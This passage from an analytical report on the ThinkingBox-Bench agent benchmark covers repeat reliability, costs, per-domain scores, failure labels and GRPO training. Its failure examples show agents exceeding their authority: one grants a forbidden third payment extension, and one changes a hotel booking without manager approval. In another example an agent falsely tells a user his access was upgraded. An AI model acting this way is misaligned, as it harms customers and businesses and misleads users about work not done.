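The HumanEval+ experiment also shows how consistent the models are on short programming tasks. With five attempts at each task, GPT-5.4 passed 93.90% of its attempts, solved 96.95% of the tasks at least once and solved 88.41% all five times. GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower average, 93.29%, but solved 92.68% of the tasks every time. On ThinkingBox-Bench, GPT-5.4 is ahead of Sol in both its average and the share of tasks it solves every time, so the more consistent of two models at one kind of work may be the less consistent at another. Opus 5 and Astra,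 which solved the most ThinkingBox-Bench tasks on every run, also tie for the most HumanEval+ tasks solved all five times, at 94.51%.

*MacAgentBench*, a 2026 benchmark, is closer to office work. Its 676 tasks, such as finding a version number in one program and setting a reminder in another, cover 25 applications on Apple computers. A script checks the computer's final state. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents*, the best combination of model and software solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts and 58.6% in all four. The highest first-attempt score in the article is 73.7%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with the OpenClaw framework, presumably the same combination.

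If that agent had a 73.7% chance of solving each task, it would solve over 99% of tasks at least once in four attempts and only about 30% all four times. The two actual figures are much closer together, so the agent must solve some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The pattern on ThinkingBox-Bench is similar, especially for Opus 5 and Astra.

Four passes in a row are much easier to achieve than 20, so the 58.6% doesn't show that agents are more dependable on a Mac than in ThinkingBox. Opus 5's share for four trials on ThinkingBox-Bench must lie between its 47.53% for 20 trials and its 66.50% for one. The Mac tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, since the team made them from 169 originals, each in four versions.

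### What repeatable success costs

Li and colleagues estimate what each model's 10,140 trials would cost and divide the total in two ways, by the number of passing trials and by the number of tasks with a perfect record:

| Model | All trials | Per passing trial | Per task passed in all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $800 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $870 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | $544 | $0.142 | $33.98 |
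| Kimi-K3 | $1,406 | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,721 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3,206 | $0.475 | $13.30 |
| o3-pro | $36,803 | $18.80 | $9,200.75 |

The order changes a lot between the last two columns. Kimi-K2.6 has the third-lowest cost per passing trial of the 18 models, but it has only 16 perfect records, so each one costs five times as much as GPT-5.4's. Astra rises from eighth place to second.

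Li and colleagues estimated these costs by counting the tokens each model used and applying the September 20, 2026 prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many providers. They used the cheapest eligible provider for each model, ignored temporary discounts, and left out providers that said they ran a compressed version of the model. The totals include failed trials but cover only the agent's own tokens, not any damage a failure would cause.

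The $6.80 for GPT-5.4 in the last column is the cost of the whole evaluation divided by the 128 tasks the model completed in every trial. It isn't the cost of completing a task reliably, because it depends on the number of trials. With five trials per task instead of 20, the evaluation would cost a quarter as much and more tasks would have perfect records, so the same model's figure would fall to less than a quarter of $6.80. The column is useful only for comparing models that went through the same 20 trials.

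It can also hide how much the last few tasks cost. Astra has 103 more perfect records than GPT-5.4 and costs $851 more to run, or about $8 for each additional task. Opus 5 has only 10 more than Astra, a difference within the margin of error, and costs another $1,485, or about $149 for each additional task. On these estimates, Astra is the better value for a company that mainly wants repeatable results.

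For a company that cares about the average, the choice between GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 depends on how expensive a failure is. Opus 5 passed 115 more trials for $2,336 more, or about $20 per extra success. That would be worth paying if a typical failure were an improper refund on a $1,450 hotel booking, but not if it were a missing tag on a ticket. The calculation assumes that Opus 5's small lead is real.

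Testing one important request thoroughly costs much less than running the whole benchmark. A trial with GPT-5.4 costs about nine cents on average, so the 299 trials needed to demonstrate a 99% success rate would cost about $26, plus the cost of the simulated user and the servers. If any of those trials failed, the company would need more trials to support the same claim.

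## Scores by model and business domain

Claude Opus 5 passes the largest share of its trials on ThinkingBox-Bench, with GPT-5.4 close behind. The main table in the current paper by Li and colleagues has scores for 14 models as their developers released them. These are 11 of the 14, with the percentage of trials each model passed (its pass@1) and the standard error of the overall figure:

| Model | Overall | Retail | Car insurance | Hotel booking | Bank IT | Consulting IT/HR |
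|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50 ± 1.91 | 80.71 | 65.80 | 49.95 | 70.62 | 66.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36 ± 1.63 | 76.33 | 62.65 | 68.12 | 65.34 | 54.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91 ± 1.66 | 67.65 | 65.30 | 60.34 | 59.09 | 57.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19 ± 1.69 | 72.35 | 54.40 | 58.94 | 56.39 | 54.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31 ± 2.03 | 71.73 | 46.55 | 55.87 | 60.87 | 56.83 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37 ± 1.55 | 82.24 | 50.80 | 61.83 | 41.35 | 51.63 |
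| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70 ± 1.56 | 64.03 | 47.85 | 53.41 | 47.88 | 45.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.26 ± 1.56 | 68.21 | 29.65 | 43.13 | 44.86 | 31.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09 ± 1.79 | 68.62 | 8.30 | 21.11 | 35.67 | 27.82 |
| o3-pro | 19.31 ± 1.17 | 37.70 | 2.95 | 17.31 | 24.28 | 14.60 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.66 ± 0.56 | 11.28 | 1.30 | 8.99 | 1.15 | 0.74 |

The other three are GLM-5.1 (33.19%), Grok-4.3 (14.38%) and Qwen3.5-9B (5.65%). An appendix covers four more models, including MiniMax-M2.5, which has the lowest score of any model, 0.19%.

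Kimi-K3 scores highest among the models that anyone can download, about nine points below Opus 5. The size of these models doesn't predict their scores well. Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), beats DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters, scores about the same as Qwen3.5-9B, with nine billion.

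### Which leads are large enough to trust

To judge a gap between two models, a reader can combine their standard errors. For Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.91² + 1.63²) ≈ 2.5 points.

A gap of at least about twice that, or five points, is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.14 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.59, so either lead could be due to chance. Its 7.31-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are within two points of one another, so their order could also be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B is clearly below all three, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is clearly below Qwen3.8-27B.

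This method is somewhat too cautious because it treats the two models' errors as unrelated. All the models attempted the same 507 tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for another. Comparing two models task by task would probably give narrower margins of error and might confirm Opus 5's lead over Sol. Li and colleagues make this comparison in their programming experiment but not for ThinkingBox-Bench.

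### Newer models without a score

The current paper has no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any version of Google's Gemini, including Gemini 4. Microsoft's post of November 6 doesn't appear to add any, since Jaloza, Kundu and Milletari give the same number of models there as in the paper, 18. As of early December 2026, no later source seems to have published scores for these models. So 66.50% is the best score among the models tested, and the best current model may score well above it.

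The nearest substitute is HANDBOOK.md, a different benchmark that tests how well agents follow company policy while using tools in five business domains. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, lists HANDBOOK.md scores on its web page *DAYJOB*. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1% and Gemini 4 Argon with 36.6%. None of the six highest-ranked models there has a ThinkingBox-Bench score, so one set of results cannot be converted into the other. The HANDBOOK.md results suggest that following company rules while using tools is still difficult for newer models.

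### Retail and the other four companies

All 14 models in the main table do best on the retailer's tasks. They average 58.81% there, compared with 39.59% for hotel bookings, 37.41% for the bank's IT desk, 36.21% for the consulting firm and 33.18% for car insurance.

Li and colleagues conclude that car insurance remains difficult for most models. But splitting the 14 models into two groups by overall score gives a different picture:

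| Average score (%) | Retail | Car insurance | Hotel booking | Bank IT | Consulting IT/HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven highest-scoring models | 73.6 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 57.4 | 55.3 |
| Seven lowest-scoring models | 44.0 | 10.2 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 17.2 |

Insurance has the lowest average score across all models because the weaker models nearly always fail there. For the better models, it is about as hard as hotel bookings or internal support. Retail is easier for both groups.

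Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with "standardized commerce workflows". They didn't measure familiarity, but the guess is plausible because online shops publish their return and delivery rules and τ-bench has offered public retail tasks since 2024. The retailer also has the shortest policy and the shortest tasks, though neither feature is enough by itself to make tasks easy. Insurance tasks are almost as short, and the consulting firm has the second-shortest policy, yet models do much worse at both companies. Five companies are too few to separate these influences. Researchers could test the guess by giving the retailer some unusual rules, keeping the policy and tasks the same length, and seeing whether scores fall.

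Opus 5 has the highest score at three of the five companies, while Kimi-K3 leads in retail and GPT-5.4 leads in hotels. Each company has only about 100 tasks, so the standard errors for the leading models are about three to five points, and no leader is clearly ahead of the model in second place. In insurance, for example, Opus 5 beats Sol by only half a point.

Some differences within individual domains are too large to dismiss. GPT-5.4 passes 68.12% of the hotel trials and Opus 5 passes 49.95%, a gap more than three times its standard error. Without the hotel tasks, Opus 5 would lead GPT-5.4 by about six points overall instead of one. A hotel company would probably get a better agent from GPT-5.4, which ranks second overall, than from Opus 5, which ranks first.

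The leading models also differ in how much their scores vary between companies. Kimi-K3's scores range from 82.24% in retail to 41.35% at the bank. Sol's best and worst scores are about 10 points apart, the smallest range among the top seven models. Sol, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are the only models above 50% at all five companies. In its August post, Microsoft called GPT-5.4 the only model to do this, but the table in that post also shows Sonnet 4.6 above 50% at all five.

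### Why a newer model can score below an older one

Newer models usually do better on ThinkingBox-Bench. Qwen3.6-27B scores 32.94%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a model of the same size released four months later, scores 51.70%. Kimi-K3 is almost 20 points ahead of Kimi-K2.6. OpenAI's scores rose from 46.28% with GPT-5.2 to 65.36% with GPT-5.4, but its two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, score lower than GPT-5.4.

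Sol's deficit of 3.45 points could be due to chance, but Astra's deficit of 7.05 points is probably real. Most of Astra's deficit comes from the insurer, where it is 16 points behind GPT-5.4, and the hotel company, where it is 12 points behind. Astra is less than five points behind at the retailer and the bank, and slightly ahead at the consulting firm.

Astra also gets the same result on every run of most tasks, so it may have a few habits that repeatedly break the same rules. Alternatively, some golden states may reject valid solutions that only a newer model would try. The paper doesn't say which models produced the transcripts that reviewers read. If most came from models available before August, the reviewers' corrections would have helped those models more.

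A newer model may also have been trained less on this kind of work. Astra ranked in the top two of the eight OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li and colleagues compared on a programming test. But Microsoft raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on ThinkingBox-Bench above Astra's by training it on similar tasks.

Reasoning settings may also affect the scores. Li and colleagues requested medium effort wherever a model offered it, but developers don't define "medium" in the same way. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), who studied nine models on nine agent benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report that OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens its effort settings allow. Two models at medium effort may therefore do very different amounts of reasoning. Surge AI's scores for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 come from the maximum setting instead.

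More reasoning might not raise every ThinkingBox-Bench score, and it could change the ranking. Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at a lower and a higher reasoning effort setting on their nine benchmarks, which included τ-bench's airline tasks. In 21 of the 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the proportion could be different now.

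The limit of 4,096 tokens per response could lower the scores of models that reason at length. In OpenAI's interface, this kind of limit covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, so a model could reach it before making its tool call. Most steps in a business task probably need far fewer tokens, but Li and colleagues don't report how often each model reached the limit. That figure would be easy to collect and would show whether the limit explains any of Astra's deficit.

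All the models also share the same general prompt and program for running the conversation. This keeps the comparison simple, but a prompt or program that suits one model may not suit another. Kapoor and colleagues found that on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with a program called BrowserUse, while OpenAI models were more accurate with one called SeeAct.

On MacAgentBench, the set of office tasks for Apple computers, changing the agent software reversed a ranking. With the OpenClaw framework, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of the tasks on the first attempt. With only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, it solved 39.2%, and GPT-5.4 led with 58.4%, according to Help Net Security. OpenClaw's advantage came mainly from ready-made recipes for common chores. On tasks without a recipe, most models did worse with OpenClaw than with the plain setup.

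ThinkingBox gives every agent the company's policy and tools but no recipes, so its scores are closer to the plain setup. A company would normally adjust the prompt to its chosen model and add instructions for its most common requests. Both changes could raise the score, by different amounts for different models.

### What changed between August and November

The scores for eight of the original 12 models are the same in the August post and the current paper. Those for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, o3-pro and Qwen3.5-9B changed, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. The largest change is for Opus 4.6:

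| Pass@1 (%) | Overall | Retail | Car insurance | Hotel booking | Bank IT | Consulting IT/HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, August | 37.91 | 74.90 | 14.65 | 28.89 | 38.03 | 34.21 |
| Opus 4.6, current | 32.09 | 68.62 | 8.30 | 21.11 | 35.67 | 27.82 |
| Sonnet 4.6, August | 58.45 | 68.93 | 58.20 | 60.38 | 53.99 | 51.14 |
| Sonnet 4.6, current | 59.19 | 72.35 | 54.40 | 58.94 | 56.39 | 54.31 |
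| o3-pro, August | 20.60 | 37.94 | 2.96 | 24.16 | 24.37 | 14.75 |
| o3-pro, current | 19.31 | 37.70 | 2.95 | 17.31 | 24.28 | 14.60 |

Opus 4.6's fall of almost six points is too large to be due to chance. The published standard error of its score, 1.79 points, mostly reflects how much the score might change with different tasks. If the team repeated all 10,140 trials on the same tasks under the same conditions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be at most about 0.7 points, less than an eighth of the actual fall.

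A stricter rule for technical errors could explain why o3-pro's score fell noticeably only at the hotel company. If the August figures left out trials that ended in a technical error and the current ones count them as failures, the score would fall wherever such errors were common. This can't explain the drop for Opus 4.6, because the share of tasks it passed at least once fell from 70.02% to 56.21%, and counting errors as failures doesn't turn a pass into a failure.

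The team therefore probably ran Opus 4.6 again with something different about the model or its settings. Li and colleagues couldn't confirm the settings they used for Claude models in the programming experiment, or which version of each model had answered. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name. Either could cause a change like this, but there is no direct evidence that one did.

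The score for Opus 4.6 is also doubtful because it is 27 points below that of Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model of the same generation. At the insurer, Opus passes 8.30% of its trials and Sonnet passes 54.40%. Opus made about 10 tool calls per trial, as Sonnet did, so it wasn't simply stopping early. Until someone repeats the test with confirmed settings, this score is weak evidence about the model.

Parts of the current paper still contain the August results. Its chart of failure rates by company matches the August scores for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and o3-pro. The chart implies that Opus 4.6 passes about 15% of insurance trials, but the main table gives 8.30%. The confidence interval for Sonnet 4.6, 55.23% to 61.66%, is centered on its August score of 58.45%, not its current score of 59.19%. The main table is the safer source for all three models.

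The published margins of error don't account for differences in model version, prompt or effort setting. For Opus 4.6, the change between versions was much larger than its standard error.

### The same models on a programming test

The team's experiment with HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, helps separate the effect of the software from the difficulty of the business tasks. The four older OpenAI models scored close to their published results when run through ThinkingBox. GPT-4o, for example, solved 84.76% of the tasks, compared with a published 87.2%.

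That check could have detected only a large distortion. The team also made a more precise comparison, with two newer models and five attempts per task. GPT-5.4 scored 0.12 points lower through ThinkingBox than directly, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.95 lower to 1.71 higher. GPT-5.2 scored 1.22 points lower, with an interval from 2.93 lower to 0.24 higher. ThinkingBox therefore probably lowers these models' scores on short programming tasks by no more than about three points.

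Li and colleagues also compared eight models on HumanEval+ and ThinkingBox-Bench. Scores ranged from 90.73% to 95.24% on HumanEval+, a spread of 4.51 points, and from 19.31% to 66.50% on ThinkingBox-Bench, a spread of 47.19 points. o3-pro trailed GPT-5.4 by 46 points on the business tasks but by only about three points on the programming tasks.

Li and colleagues see this as consistent with ThinkingBox-Bench testing abilities that writing short programs doesn't require, such as asking for missing information and applying a policy. o3-pro's results fit that reading, since a model that solves 90% of the programming tasks isn't weak at everything. But HumanEval+ is too easy to separate these models. All eight score near the maximum, and they might have seen the public tasks during training. A harder programming test might spread them out as much as ThinkingBox-Bench does.

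The models' rankings on the two tests are also only loosely related. The rank correlation is 0.50, or 0.71 without Opus 4.6, where 1 would mean identical rankings and about 0 would mean unrelated ones. Because so many models score nearly the same on HumanEval+, even 0.71 is weak evidence of a connection.

A second version of the experiment gave the models a tool for running Python and asked them to test each program before answering. The tool changed scores by less than two points, but the models differed in how often they used it. Five of the eight used it in all 820 attempts, GPT-5.2 in 662, Opus 4.6 in 49 and o3-pro in 25, although the instructions were the same. Opus 4.6 and o3-pro also have the two lowest scores of the eight on ThinkingBox-Bench, and GPT-5.2 has the third lowest. This pattern suggests that the low scores of Opus 4.6 and o3-pro may come partly from how closely they follow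 instructions about tools, or from settings that affect this. However, eight models are too few to rule out coincidence, and both models call tools regularly in the business tasks.

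## How failed runs go wrong

When a trial fails, ThinkingBox lists the records that don't match the golden state. The list might show that a ticket has the wrong status, but not how the agent came to leave it that way. Li and colleagues therefore wrote rules that sort failed trials by what appears in the log of messages, tool calls and tool results. Each failed trial gets exactly one of four labels:

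| Label | What the log shows | Average share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecovered tool problem | A tool returned an error, refused an action or found nothing, and the agent didn't recover | 79.9% |
| No change attempted | The agent looked things up but never tried to make a change that the task required | 2.9% |
| Incomplete resolution for the user | The agent ended with an incomplete, contradictory or premature answer | 7.0% |
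| Wrong change to a record | A tool changed a record successfully, but the change was wrong for the task | 10.3% |

These averages cover the 14 models in the paper's main table, weighted equally. In its August post, Microsoft gave a similar figure for tool problems, 77.5%, for the original 12 models.

The tool label applies when the agent writes a call badly, and also when the system refuses a well-formed call and the agent carries on as if it had worked.

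### Five failed requests

Li and colleagues publish one complete failed trial for each label. The example of a tool problem takes place at the bank's IT desk. Daniel Wright, who has just been promoted, has read-only access to a program called Admin Panel and wants permission to make changes. The agent looks up the policy, his job and his current access. It then requests the higher level through the access system, which returns an error saying that he "already has access to this application". The agent tells him that it has updated his access, which is still read-only. It should have removed the old access, granted the new level, checked the result and recorded the change in a ticket. The error message did not indicate this procedure, though the agent had just seen that his access was read-only.

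In the missing fitness tracker run, the trial with no attempted change, the agent finds the ticket but never puts it on hold. It first searches by the customer's email address and finds nothing, because the ticket system files tickets under a user number. The failed search doesn't count as an unrecovered tool problem because the agent then searches by user number and finds the ticket.

The incomplete resolution involves the $745 stand mixer, which is stuck at a distribution center 15 days after it was due. The agent correctly tells the customer that she doesn't qualify for compensation and opens a ticket. It then marks the ticket as solved, although the carrier hasn't found or delivered the mixer and the ticket should be on hold. Its last message is only the fragment "In the meantime?"

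In one example of a wrong change, a car insurance customer asks for more time to pay an overdue $210. Her tier allows two payment arrangements in 12 months. The agent finds that she has already had two and writes that number on the ticket. It then grants a third extension, tells her that her account now shows three arrangements, and marks the ticket as solved. Every tool that changed a record worked without an error.

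Microsoft's November post also describes a $1,450 hotel booking that Qwen3.8-27B changed without the required manager's approval in 15 of 20 trials. In the other five, according to PyTorchKR, it left the booking unchanged and got every record right.

### What the labels count

Li and colleagues apply their rules in a fixed order and stop at the first one that fits. They check first for an unrecovered tool problem, then for the absence of any attempted change, then for an incomplete resolution, and finally for a wrong change. So if an agent fails to recover from an empty search, updates the wrong customer's booking and ends mid-sentence, the trial counts only as a tool problem.

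The mixer trial shows how the order of the rules can hide the real fault. It has both a wrong ticket status and a strange last message, and the rule about messages comes first. But the ticket status made the trial fail, because no retail task checks the agent's wording. The agent had already explained the delay and the policy before its last message. That message looks incomplete because the agent updated the ticket partway through asking whether it could help with anything else, then finished the sentence.

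The database comparison gives an idea of how many wrong changes the order hides. In the study of 12 models, 43.30% of failures included an unintended extra change, but the wrong-change label averaged 12.1% for the original 12 models. Even allowing for differences in how the team calculated the two figures, at least a quarter of all failures must include an unwanted change but have another label.

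Only 2.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's 4,898 failures, about 103 trials, have the wrong-change label. The model made 15 unauthorized room changes in the hotel task alone. Either that task accounts for about a seventh of the model's wrong changes, or some of the 15 have another label because of something else in the log.

Tool errors are also common in runs that pass. For example, a membership lookup failed during GPT-5.4's successful upgrade of Taylor Brooks's account. Across all trials, the share of calls that return an error differs little between strong and weak models. It is about 16% for both Claude Opus 5, the highest-scoring model in the paper, and Qwen3.5-9B, one of the weakest. Opus 5 averages 1.68 errors per trial. If those errors were spread at random across passed and failed trials, about four in five trials of each kind would contain at least one.

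The label therefore depends heavily on whether the agent recovered, and Li and colleagues don't explain how their rules decide this. For example, GPT-5.4 had no reason to repeat the failed membership lookup, but if it had later forgotten to close the ticket, a simple rule might have attributed the failure to the lookup. The team also doesn't report comparing its labels with the judgments of people who read the same logs.

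This uncertainty makes the differences between models hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 have the highest shares of tool problems, 97.0% and 96.4%, while Qwen3.5-9B has the lowest, 62.5%. Strong models may make few other kinds of mistake, or the rules may be counting harmless errors in their logs.

Li and colleagues call the labels "observable diagnostics" and warn that they don't identify a unique cause. Microsoft gave a similar warning in its November post, but in its August post it had concluded that only 7.9% of failed runs "fail because of the final response". The database comparison found wrong records in all but about 1% of failures, so the final response alone can explain at most about 1% of them.

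The 79.9% means that about four fifths of a typical model's failures have a tool problem in the log that the rules count as unrecovered. It doesn't mean that better tool handling would turn that many failures into passes. The Admin Panel trial would probably have failed even if the access system had accepted the request, because the agent ended the conversation without creating the required ticket. Li and colleagues treat the missing ticket as a consequence of the error, but the agent didn't record the change even though it told Daniel that the change had gone through.

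### How to find the cause

Failure attribution is the search for the step that made an agent fail. According to *HPFA* (2026), a paper on the subject, checks against a fixed specification can detect known failure patterns but can't determine which component caused a failure or where it began. The ThinkingBox labels have the same limitation.

A stronger method is to change one step and see whether the result changes. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a system that does this with failed runs to find which steps affect the outcome, and looks for the smallest edit that turns the failure into a success. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) summarizes similar systems, including DoVer, which edits the state partway through a run to test a suspected cause, and AgenTracer, whose developers inserted faults to produce training examples.

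Asking a language model what would have happened takes fewer resources than rerunning the agent with a correction. *DeFA* (2026) uses a model to read the log and judge, for each suspicious step, whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether doing so would have saved the run. This can narrow the search, but the judgments are predictions that nobody has tested by running the corrected version.

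ThinkingBox would suit experiments that change a step in a run, because its sessions are repeatable. A researcher could repeat the Admin Panel run up to the error, remove Daniel's old access and let the agent continue. If the agent then granted the new access but still created no ticket, the error wouldn't be the only cause of the failure.

One successful rerun would prove little, however, because Qwen3.8-27B handles the hotel booking correctly in a quarter of its trials without help. The researcher would have to continue from the same point many times, with and without the correction, and compare the pass rates. Doing this for a random sample of failures with each label would show how many of the tool problems caused the run to fail.

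People can also read the logs to find the decisive step. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes 115 failed runs, some from τ-bench, in which people marked the first error the agent couldn't recover from and sorted these errors into nine categories. Malformed calls, misread tool results and broken connections each have their own category, whereas all three could fall under ThinkingBox's tool label. Separating them helps developers because each needs a different fix.

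The same researchers built AgentRx, a program that derives checks from tool descriptions and company rules and applies them at each step. A language model then uses the results to pick the decisive error. AgentRx found the right step 23.6 percentage points more often than prompting a language model alone. The human labels needed for comparison are expensive and often ambiguous, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). The 14 models in ThinkingBox-Bench's main table produced about 84,000 failures, so people could read only a sample. Reading a few hundred would give a useful estimate of how often the tool label names the real cause.

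### Differences between the five companies

Li and colleagues also give the labels for each company, combining the failures of 15 models:

| Share of failures (%) | Retail | Hotel booking | Car insurance | Bank IT | Consulting IT/HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecovered tool problem | 73.8 | 84.0 | 51.3 | 81.7 | 75.2 |
| No change attempted | 4.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Incomplete resolution for the user | 11.7 | 11.3 | 15.1 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
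| Wrong change to a record | 9.8 | 3.5 | 29.9 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

Every failure counts equally in this table, so weak models have more influence than they do on the 79.9% average.

Wrong changes are unusually common at the car insurance company, where they make up 29.9% of failures, compared with 3.5% at the hotel company. As a share of all trials, including successful ones, roughly one in five insurance trials gets this label, compared with one in fifty hotel trials.

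The payment extension suggests a reason. The insurer has many limits and eligibility rules, and an agent can break one without seeing an error, as happened when the billing tool carried out a forbidden extension. Nearly half of the insurance failures contain no unrecovered tool problem, so watching the logs for tool errors would be a poor safeguard for an insurer.

But the order of the rules may exaggerate the contrast. Hotel tasks need almost twice as many actions as insurance tasks, so a hotel agent may have more chances to run into a tool problem that hides a later wrong change. The unauthorized room changes show that wrong changes do happen at the hotel company. However, most models take about as many turns on insurance tasks as on hotel tasks, so the insurance runs aren't clearly simpler. Tool error counts for each company would help settle this, but Li and colleagues publish them only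 by model.

### What might prevent these failures

In its August post, Microsoft advises developers to have agents interpret every tool result, change the plan after a failed action, and verify the records before reporting success. The Admin Panel case supports all three. One more lookup would have shown that Daniel still had read-only access, and the agent could then have removed it and tried again.

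Reading a record back helps only when the record differs from what the agent meant to do. It wouldn't have prevented the payment extension, because the agent saw the third arrangement and reported it. It also wouldn't have helped with the mixer, because the agent meant to mark the ticket as solved and did. In both retail cases, the agent needed to compare the ticket's status with the store's rules before ending the conversation.

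Before granting a payment extension, the agent has to compare the number of earlier arrangements with the limit. Telling it to look up the number wouldn't be enough, because it did that. Building the limit into the billing tool would be more dependable, so that the tool rejects a third extension whatever the agent decides. Similarly, the hotel's booking system could block a room change until a manager's approval is on file.

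These safeguards have drawbacks. Someone has to program each rule and keep it up to date, and approvals take managers' time. The safeguards also produce more refusals, which the agent must handle properly. When the access system refused the Admin Panel request, the agent still told Daniel it had made the change.

In its November post, Microsoft suggests that developers classify errors so that the agent retries only when a retry might work, give the agent only the tools the job needs, and require human approval for changes that are hard to reverse. Classifying errors would have been useful in the Admin Panel case, where the same request would presumably have been refused again. Microsoft says it hasn't measured how much each of these suggestions helps. The only remedy it has measured on ThinkingBox-Bench is further training.

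Evidence from other kinds of work is limited. The system in *CausalFlow* turned failed runs into successful ones by correcting individual steps, but the researchers tested it on mathematics, programming, question answering and medical browsing, not on changes to business records. It also starts from runs that are known to have failed. ThinkingBox can identify these runs using the golden state, but a company handling a live request has no golden state.

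Testing the simpler remedies on ThinkingBox-Bench would be fairly cheap. A team could add one instruction, such as "read the record again before you report success", and run GPT-5.4 20 times on each of the 507 tasks for about $870 in agent tokens, plus the cost of the extra lookups. Each instruction would need a separate run to show which one helped. Building limits into the tools would be harder to assess this way because it would change the tasks, so the results would no longer be comparable with the published scores.

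## Using the verdict to train agents

ThinkingBox's pass-or-fail verdict can also be used to train agents, because a program produces it and can do so thousands of times without human help. Microsoft used the verdict to train three Qwen models. The best of them, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 51.70% of its ThinkingBox-Bench trials before training and 60.78% after.

### Learning from passes and failures

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and changes slightly so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. NVIDIA's developer guide *Mastering Agentic Techniques* recommends this method for agents that keep making the same mistakes with tools or fail in long workflows, because better prompts and tools don't always change that behavior.

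In ThinkingBox, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Nobody has to write out a correct sequence of tool calls for the model to copy. But a run may include a dozen tool calls and several messages, and a single reward for the whole run doesn't show which of them mattered.

Microsoft trained its models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. It compares several attempts at the same task:

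1. The model attempts one task several times, always from the same starting records. Microsoft used groups of eight attempts.
2. ThinkingBox gives each attempt a reward, r, of 1 or 0.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result is the attempt's advantage: A = (r − average) / standard deviation.
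4. The program adjusts the model so that the words and tool calls in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a training task resembles the $1,450 room change, which the untrained Qwen3.8-27B handled correctly a quarter of the time. In a typical group of eight attempts, two pass and six fail. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.6. Over many such groups, the model becomes more likely to wait for the manager's approval before changing the room.

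If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from these groups, although they take as much computing time as any other. Fewer than 1% of groups have identical results when the true success rate is 50%, but about 10% do at a rate of 25%, and 66% do at 95%.

The formula also gives more weight to the rarer result. If seven attempts pass and one fails, the failure has an advantage of −2.6 and each pass has an advantage of 0.4. Training on tasks that the model usually passes therefore mostly discourages its occasional mistakes, which it must eliminate to pass a task 20 times out of 20.

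### Choosing tasks of middling difficulty

Groups of attempts that all pass or all fail are wasted, so developers look for tasks that a model passes some of the time. AfterQuery, a company that trained a model on command-line tasks, kept those with a success rate between 10% and 80%. Microsoft also selected tasks by success rate, but allowed for the uncertainty in a rate measured from a few attempts.

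Li and colleagues started with a larger collection of tasks, none of them in ThinkingBox-Bench, and had each model attempt every candidate task before training. From k passes in n attempts, they calculated a Jeffreys posterior:

Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½).

This is a probability distribution over the model's possible success rates on the task. The two halves come from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for an unknown rate. They in effect add half a pass and half a failure to the record, so a task with no passes still has some chance of being merely difficult.

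The team divided the success rates into five bands and put each task in the band with the most probability. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts per task. With eight, the probabilities would be as follows:

| Passes in 8 attempts | Too hard (below 8%) | Hard (8–40%) | Medium (40–60%) | Easy (60–90%) | Too easy (90% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 68% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
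| 3 | 1% | 54% | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 44% | 28% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 81% |

For example, a task with three passes has the distribution Beta(3.5, 5.5). The probability that its true success rate lies between 8% and 40% is 54%, more than for any other band, so the task counts as hard.

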